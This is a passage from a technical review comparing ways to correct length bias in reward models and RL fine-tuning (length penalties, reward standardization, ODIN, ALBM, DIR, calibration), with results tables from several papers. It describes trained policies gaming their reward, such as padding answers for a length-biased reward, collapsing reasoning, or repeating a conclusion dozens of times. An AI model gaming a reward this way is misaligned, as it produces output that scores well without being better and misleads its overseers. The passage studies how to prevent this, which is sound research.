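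Penalizing only correct answers would help in this case. On the hard problem, short attempts would earn 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 on average and long ones 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. The policy would still learn to answer the easy problem briefly. But restricting the penalty this way doesn't guarantee good results. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance, and that one of two causes is a mismatch between the penalty and the problem's difficulty.

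Accuracy can fall suddenly as answers get shorter. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with a length penalty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The larger model could drop 90% of its reasoning and still answer correctly, but the smaller model's answers shortened much less. According to the paper, accuracy under the usual penalties "collapses sharply" once answers are shorter than the model needs. The same thing happened in Su and Cardie's run with a fixed penalty.

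The paper's remedy is to make the penalty more lenient on long responses and to add the length term to the reward of 1 for a correct answer instead of subtracting it. This keeps the rewards for correct and wrong answers further apart.

The DLER runs by Liu and colleagues suggest that better RL optimization lets answers become much shorter before accuracy suffers, although the Nemotron model still lost some accuracy on AIME 2024. A small loss per answer may be acceptable if the saved tokens allow more attempts. Liu and colleagues report that generating several short answers in parallel gave their 7-billion-parameter model 28% higher accuracy than the original DeepSeek-R1 version, with less delay.

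In the GR³ experiments, the penalty based on standard deviations reduced accuracy on MATH500 but not on the harder AIME problems, so length penalties don't always hurt accuracy most on hard problems.

The evidence for writing tasks is thinner. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) gave truncated responses a reward of zero and subtracted 0.5 · length / maximum length from the reward. This worked well for Qwen2.5-7B on a yes-or-no task about flaws in stories. The researchers suspect such a penalty would be harder to balance in long-form writing, where the length of the text is part of the task.

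### Signs of over-correction

The clearest way to check a corrected reward model is to measure its accuracy separately on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* reports these accuracies for reward models built from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, and trained on WebGPT. "Balanced" means that the researchers balanced the training pairs by length, and ALBM is the paper's own prompt-dependent method.

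| Reward model | All pairs | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 0.51 |
| Balanced | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | −0.07 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | −0.02 |

The balanced model and ODIN are less accurate when the longer answer is right, which suggests that they now favor short answers. Correlation alone would not show how they differ from ALBM, because it is close to zero for all three corrected models.

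The ordinary reward model's accuracy figures imply that people chose the longer answer in about 59% of pairs. That model scored the longer answer higher in about 74% of pairs, the balanced model and ODIN in about 48%, and ALBM in about 60%. By this rough measure, the ordinary model overvalued length, and the balanced model and ODIN overcorrected. Matching people's rate is a reasonable target only if their preference for length is justified, which can't be determined from the labels.

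The researchers then trained policies with PPO against each reward model. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model, which averaged 261 tokens. The remaining comparisons were ties:

| Policy | Average length | Wins and losses, longer answer preferred in the data | Wins and losses, shorter answer preferred in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 198 | 12% and 52% | 20% and 48% |
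| Balanced | 125 | 20% and 56% | 30% and 34% |
| ODIN | 206 | 26% and 40% | 30% and 22% |
| ALBM | 228 | 40% and 30% | 34% and 26% |

ODIN clearly lost on the half of the prompts labeled "length-sensitive" and gained on the other half. Its overall result, 28% wins and 31% losses, makes the correction look harmless because it combines the two. The split is crude, however. "Length-sensitive" means only that the preferred answer was not the shorter one. That answer may have won because it was correct, and the prompt may not have needed a long answer.

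Answers shorter than the SFT model's are another warning sign. The balanced policy wrote 37% less than the SFT model and lost to the ordinary policy far more often than it won. The judge, GPT-4o, may have been biased toward longer answers, which could explain part of that deficit.

One run by Singhal and colleagues suggests that length alone is not enough to judge whether answers are too short. Balancing the Stack data by length lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9% and its correlation with length from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained with it averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, but annotators preferred its answers to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. Most of standard PPO's answers ran into the generation limit, so annotators may have preferred the shorter answers because they were complete.

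A developer should check answer quality on prompts where brevity is most likely to hurt, such as explicit requests for detail, questions with false premises and problems that take several steps.

### Making the correction depend on the prompt

ALBM, short for adaptive length bias mitigation, doesn't remove the length effect but lets the prompt determine its weight. The reward model has three outputs: a quality score q, a length score l, and a weight g computed from the prompt alone. The final reward is

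r(x, y) = q(x, y) + g(x) · l(x, y)

Suppose an answer's total score is its quality score plus g times its length score. A longer answer has a quality score of 0.60 and a length score of 1.0, while a shorter one has a quality score of 0.70 and a length score of 0.4. With g = 0, the shorter answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. With g = 0.5, the longer answer scores higher, 1.10 to 0.90. The order changes at a g of about 0.17.

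Training fits q and l together on the preference pairs, applying the usual Bradley–Terry loss to the final reward and to each output separately. Another term pushes the correlation between q and length toward zero and raises the correlation between l and length. A last term keeps the weights that produce q and l at right angles, so that the two scores rely on different features. Scoring an answer takes only 0.75% longer than with an ordinary reward model.

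To see whether g adapts sensibly, the researchers used questions from four Reddit communities, covering academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They measured accuracy with the preferred answer lengthened and the rejected one shortened, and again with the reverse. A large difference between the two means length strongly influences the score. Across the four communities, ALBM's dependence on length followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than ODIN's or the ordinary model's did.

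ALBM was more accurate than the balanced model and ODIN in all five settings that the researchers tested, but it beat the ordinary reward model in only two:

| Setting | Ordinary | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | 62.2% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic conversations | 63.4% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Stack | 60.7% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

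The PPO result is more encouraging, because ALBM's policy won more often than the ordinary policy on both halves of the data, with answers 13% shorter. The comparison covers one small model and one dataset, and the researchers acknowledge they don't know which combinations of model and data produce severe length bias.

ALBM can also learn the wrong weights. It estimates g from the same preferences that contain the length bias, so if raters favor padding on a certain kind of prompt, g will probably be high there. The policy can then raise its reward on those prompts by writing more.

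When a program can check the answers, the success rate on a prompt gives a more direct guide. *Apriel-Reasoner* multiplies the penalty on correct answers by s^γ, where s is the share of attempts that solve the problem and γ is a constant of zero or more (not the calibration constant). With γ = 1, correct answers to a problem that the policy solves 80% of the time get eight times the penalty of equally long correct answers to one it solves 10% of the time. Wrong answers get a fixed fraction of the standard penalty, and answers cut off at the limit always get the full penalty, so the policy can't avoid it by never finishing.

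*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, also describes a cap on the reward for shortening correct answers. The developers of Light-R1, a reasoning model, used this cap to keep answers from becoming much too short early in training. If a developer applies the cap to every response, not only correct ones, it requires no answer key, so unlike the success rate, it could also work with a learned reward model.

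## How do the corrections compare in RL runs?

No correction has performed best in every RL comparison, and only a few studies have compared several corrections by training policies online in the same setup. In the best-known study, from 2023, a length penalty and omitting long answers each worked on only one of three datasets. Standardizing the reward worked on all three but clearly lowered the win rate on two. In a larger set of runs from 2024, a tuned penalty helped, but less than retraining the reward model. No one appears to have published a test of post-hoc calibration of a preference reward model inside PPO.

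### Four corrections to the same PPO run

Singhal and colleagues trained policies on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD with standard PPO and with each of four corrections. The corrections were standardizing the reward, applying their length penalty with α = σ / N, tripling β from 0.04 to 0.12, and replacing overlong answers with others from the batch. Each cell gives the average length in tokens, the win rate against standard PPO and the average reward. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the win rate and 50%, and "failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

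| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 42%*, −0.45 | 203, 42%*, 0.05 | 59, 37%*, 4.4 |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50%, 0.25 | 257, 50%, 0.74 | 94, 50%, 5.50 |
| Standardized reward | 128, 49%, −0.05 | 249, 46%*, 0.40 | 82, 41%*, 5.00 |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44%*, 5.20 |
| Tripled β | 120, 45%*, −0.06 | 250, 45%*, 0.30 | 97, 43%*, 5.20 |
| Long answers omitted | 127, 48%, −0.13 | Failed | Failed |

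On WebGPT, standardization and omission cut answers by almost half, and the annotators liked them about as much as standard PPO's. On RLCD, every correction that converged clearly lost to standard PPO. The length penalty produced the shortest answers there and had the highest win rate of the three, although its lead of one to three points is within the noise. Tripling β on RLCD didn't shorten answers.

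In all eight corrected runs that converged, answers were still 20% to 64% longer than the SFT model's. Singhal and colleagues also found that length accounted for about the same share of the reward gain as under standard PPO. The corrections therefore seem to have weakened the optimization overall rather than redirected it from length to content.

Changing the preference data sometimes worked better. One change was to balance the pairs by length. Another was to add 25% more pairs, each labeling a prompt's rejected answer as better than a good answer to a different prompt. The added pairs teach the reward model to check whether an answer is relevant. On WebGPT, the resulting policy averaged 139 tokens and won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. On Stack it won 58% with answers as long as standard PPO's, and on RLCD it won 44% with longer answers. In these experiments, only the two policies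 trained on Stack with balanced or added data beat standard PPO.

### Why standardizing the reward shortens answers

Standardization replaces the reward with

r′ = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are moving averages of the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in recent batches. The formula doesn't mention length. Subtracting μ changes every answer's reward by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which answers PPO favors. Dividing by σ changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, which has the same effect as multiplying β by σ. If σ is above 1, the policy stays closer to the SFT model and its shorter answers. If σ is below 1, the policy moves further away, and a length-biased reward makes its answers longer.

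Both effects appear in the running example with β = 1. The original rewards have a standard deviation of 0.195, and standardizing them raises the optimal policy's average length from 269 tokens to 322. If the rewards are 20 times as large, standardizing them lowers the average length from 371 tokens to 322.

The 2023 results fit this explanation on two datasets. Standardizing rewards gave nearly the same length and reward as tripling β on WebGPT, and nearly the same length on Stack, as one would expect if σ was around 3. The fit is weaker on RLCD, where the length was 82 tokens with standardization and 97 with tripled β.

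Standardization is therefore a way of setting β that adapts to the reward model's scale. It has no effect on GRPO's advantages, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any earlier division of all the group's rewards by the same number.

Normalizing and clipping the reward does not remove its length bias. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) did both in its PPO runs but still added a separate correction for length. It trained a second model, a "bias-only expert", to absorb the length bias while the main reward model learned what people value.

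### The ranking depends on the yardstick

The uncorrected reward is a poor measure of a correction because training with a correction is almost guaranteed to lower it. Standard PPO maximizes the uncorrected reward minus the KL penalty, so a policy trained on any other objective should score lower on that quantity. In the running example with β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.0025 per token lowers the average uncorrected reward from 0.97 to 0.74. The drop would be the same if the longer answers contained only padding.

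If the judge prefers longer answers, an uncorrected policy's length raises its ordinary win rate. Length-controlled win rates are meant to remove this effect using a fitted regression. But if nearly all of a policy's answers are much shorter than the baseline's, few comparisons are between answers of similar length, and the regression has to extrapolate.

The choice of evaluation can reverse a result. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, GRPO training without a length correction raised Qwen3-4B's Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 6.

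One check that needs no regression is to compare a corrected policy with a random mixture of the SFT model and standard PPO. Suppose that a system answers each prompt with one of these two models, chosen by a weighted coin toss. Its average length and its win rate against standard PPO then lie on a straight line between the two models' figures. A useful correction should beat the mixture that has the same average length:

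| Dataset | Correction | Length | Win rate | Win rate of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Standardized reward | 128 | 49% | 44% |
| WebGPT | Long answers omitted | 127 | 48% | 44% |
| WebGPT | Tripled β | 120 | 45% | 43% |
| Stack | Standardized reward | 249 | 46% | 49% |
| Stack | Tripled β | 250 | 45% | 49% |
| RLCD | Length penalty | 72 | 44% | 42% |
| RLCD | Standardized reward | 82 | 41% | 46% |

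Tripling β on RLCD produced longer answers than standard PPO, so that run has no matching mixture, and it also lost to standard PPO. Standardization beats the mixture on WebGPT but loses to it on the other two datasets. The length penalty's one successful run slightly beats the mixture. No correction beats the mixture on more than one dataset, though each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so only the largest gaps are informative.

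The mixture doesn't remove the annotators' preference for length. It only gives both sides of each comparison the same average length.

### A length penalty tuned over many runs

The 2023 comparison tested one main setting of each correction, so a poor result could reflect a badly chosen coefficient. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) swept the settings of two RL algorithms, PPO and ReMax, and plotted answer quality against length. ReMax replaces PPO's value function with the reward of the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most likely token.

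The policy and the reward model both started from Vicuna-7B. The reward model learned from about 22,000 human comparisons in the OpenAssistant dataset. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers to 300 open-ended prompts with Vicuna's own answers, and the researchers computed

win score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / number of prompts

A score of 50 means the policy did as well as the SFT model. The researchers then traced each method's Pareto front, which shows the best win score any run achieved at each length. A method with a higher front gives better answers at the same length, as judged by GPT-4.

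Their penalty was r − α · len with a constant α. They considered updating α during training, because the value that removes the correlation between reward and length is

α = covariance of reward and length / variance of length

and both quantities change as the policy changes. In the running example, this value is 0.00165 while the four answers are equally common. It falls to 0.00085 once the optimal policy at β = 0.1 has shifted toward C and D. A constant α that is right at the start can therefore be twice too large later.

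The length penalty raised the front under both algorithms, even with a constant α. ODIN, a reward model trained to separate quality from length, raised it further. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalty's linear form, which can only remove a linear relationship between reward and length.

The researchers had less computing power for the penalty runs and did fewer of them. Each method's front consists of its best results, so a method with more runs has more chances of a lucky one. With 300 prompts and a third of comparisons tied, a single win score has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The researchers restricted the comparison to runs with the same RL settings to make it fairer.

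A human comparison supports the ranking. Eight college students compared answers from ODIN policies with answers from policies trained with the ordinary reward model and a length penalty, at matched average lengths of about 220, 238 and 265 tokens. They preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths, and by a wider margin at the longer ones. Each comparison used only 60 prompts.

The sweeps also tested settings that limit length indirectly:

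- A higher β prevented excessive growth in length, but the policy stayed closer to the SFT model and its win score fell.
- Tighter PPO clipping raised the front by about 2.5 points.
- Capping the reward at a maximum value helped at some thresholds, but a cap that was too low stopped the policy from learning.
- Reusing each batch of samples for more updates tended to make answers longer.

These settings also interacted. When the researchers capped the reward, β had almost no effect and the best clipping range became harder to identify. They found no simple rule for tuning all the settings together.

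### Comparisons with newer reward models

A fixed penalty did worse in a PPO comparison with a more recent reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on about 80,000 pairs. The preferred texts were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens versus 707), but the ordinary reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with length on a separate benchmark.

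Their own method, DIR, trains a small classifier to tell from the reward model's internal representations which answer in a pair is longer. The reward model trains at the same time to make this harder. The researchers compared DIR with several alternatives, including a penalty of 0.001 times the length, the two-expert method, ALBM, and InfoRM, which compresses the reward model's representations without targeting length. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks after one pass of PPO through 20,000 prompts:

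| Reward used in PPO | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Ordinary reward model with length penalty | 61.4% | 56.5% |
| Two experts | 63.1% | 57.9% |
| ALBM | 63.9% | 57.7% |
| InfoRM | 62.8% | 55.3% |
| DIR | 66.2% | 59.3% |

The penalty lowered the average for both policies, but by much more for the one based on Llama 3.1. That policy's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 76.0% on grade-school math and from 72.3% to 65.1% on MMLU, but rose from 53.9% to 78.9% on RACE, a reading test. These large changes in opposite directions may partly reflect how the policy formats its answers. The experiment used only one penalty coefficient, so it doesn't show how a tuned penalty would have done.

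DIR's lead has a similar weakness. About three quarters of its gain over the Llama 3.1 starting model comes from one trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. DIR also only lowered the correlation between reward and length to 0.47, so removing length bias may not be the main reason for the improvement.

The results on open-ended requests are more relevant to length. On Arena-Hard, the Llama 3.1 policy trained with DIR averaged 679 tokens, compared with 722 for ALBM and 754 for the baseline. It beat the baseline in 54.3% of comparisons, the highest win rate of the methods tested. The judge was a large Qwen model, and the researchers were testing their own method.

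In online preference learning, the policy repeatedly trains on newly labeled pairs of its own answers. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports tests of a length penalty at the labeling stage of this process, with α = 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Setting α to 0.001 shortened answers most in the first round, but the overall reduction was small and performance fell. Adding Park and colleagues' length term to the DPO loss shortened answers by only 6%, from 1,709 to 1,613.

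Dong and colleagues also used a coefficient of 0.001 in repeated rounds of DPO, and their model's answers became 42% shorter. So the same coefficient can have very different effects even in similar training loops.

Weng and colleagues' test, described earlier, is the most direct comparison that uses GRPO with a learned reward. Their own method, QGLAS, kept more of the quality gain than GR³ or NVIDIA's method while reducing length by about the same amount.

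### Subtracting a fitted length effect inside PPO

The closest test of calibration inside PPO used a mathematics reward instead of a human-preference reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026) took a value function that had learned in an earlier PPO run to predict whether a solution would be correct, froze it, and used its predictions as the reward for further training of a 4-billion-parameter model.

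This score favored short answers. Among answers to the same problem that were all correct or all wrong, score and length had a correlation of −0.43. With the raw score as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning, and its answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps.

They estimated the length effect separately for correct and wrong answers, so that the correction would leave the difference between the two groups in place. Huang and colleagues' calibration can't do this because it uses only scores and lengths. In four PPO runs, the researchers subtracted none, part or all of the fitted curve. They measured the strength of each correction by how much it varied among answers to the same problem, as a percentage of the score gap between correct and wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2%:

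| Strength of the correction | Change in length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% (full curve) | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Without a correction, the policy exploited the preference for short answers. With the full curve, its answers grew longer instead, and it learned to repeat its conclusion. The average number of times an answer stated its conclusion rose from 1.8 to 67.9.

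The full correction reached the highest peak accuracy, above the 25.0% peak of PPO trained on correct answers, but had the lowest final accuracy. Its peak is partly luck because it is the best of several evaluations, and the researchers' adjustment for this lowers it to 25.7%. Each correction strength had only one run, and the runs lasted between 87 and 257 steps, so the exact order is uncertain.

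Training became stable when the researchers turned the corrected score into a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, so an answer above the threshold gained nothing from a higher score. Three runs lasted more than 300 steps without the same drift in length. The researchers set the threshold using 512 answers that a program had marked as correct or wrong. A preference reward model has no such marks, so any threshold would be partly arbitrary.

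Best-of-n results suggest another difficulty for calibration in GRPO. Lamparth and colleagues applied LOWESS calibration to scores on AlpacaEval, and the average pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the correlation became negative and stronger than before for three of four recent reward models. On grade-school math, it became stronger for all four, but positive, favoring long answers. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it would train on these within-prompt errors even though the pooled correlation is close to zero.

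### What each correction requires

The table covers evidence from online RL with a learned preference reward, except where it mentions mathematics. It leaves out DPO on a fixed set of answers, where calibration has its best results.

| Correction | Information needed | Coefficients to set | Evidence in online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length penalty | Answer lengths | α | Tuned penalty improved quality at a given length for Chen and colleagues. One untuned value lowered benchmark scores for Li, Cheng and colleagues |
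| Penalty scaled by σ | Answer lengths and batch rewards | Length N | Converged on one of three datasets for Singhal and colleagues |
| Penalty adjusted to a length budget | Answer lengths | Budget, step size, ceiling | Mathematics only |
| Reward standardization | Batch rewards | Averaging window, β | Converged on all three datasets, with a clear loss in win rate on two |
| Higher β | None | β | Shortened answers inconsistently and lowered win rates |
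| Omission of long answers | Answer lengths | Threshold | Converged on one of three datasets |
| Different averaging in the GRPO loss | Answer lengths | None, or a constant divisor | Comparisons use mathematics |
| Multiplicative factor (GR³) | Lengths in the group and non-negative rewards | κ | Strong in its developers' chat runs, weaker in Weng and colleagues' test |
| Length bonus added to advantages (QGLAS) | Rewards and lengths in the group | Bonus strength | Strong, but only in its developers' own runs |
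| Reward model retrained against length | Preference pairs | Weights of the added losses | ODIN, ALBM and DIR did well in PPO, mostly in their developers' tests. The 2026 paper on FiMi-RM also reports a higher win rate in one GRPO run |
| Post-hoc calibration | A few hundred scored answers or more | Bandwidth, γ | No PPO or GRPO test with a preference reward model. The nearest is the mathematics run in *Unlocking the Critic* |
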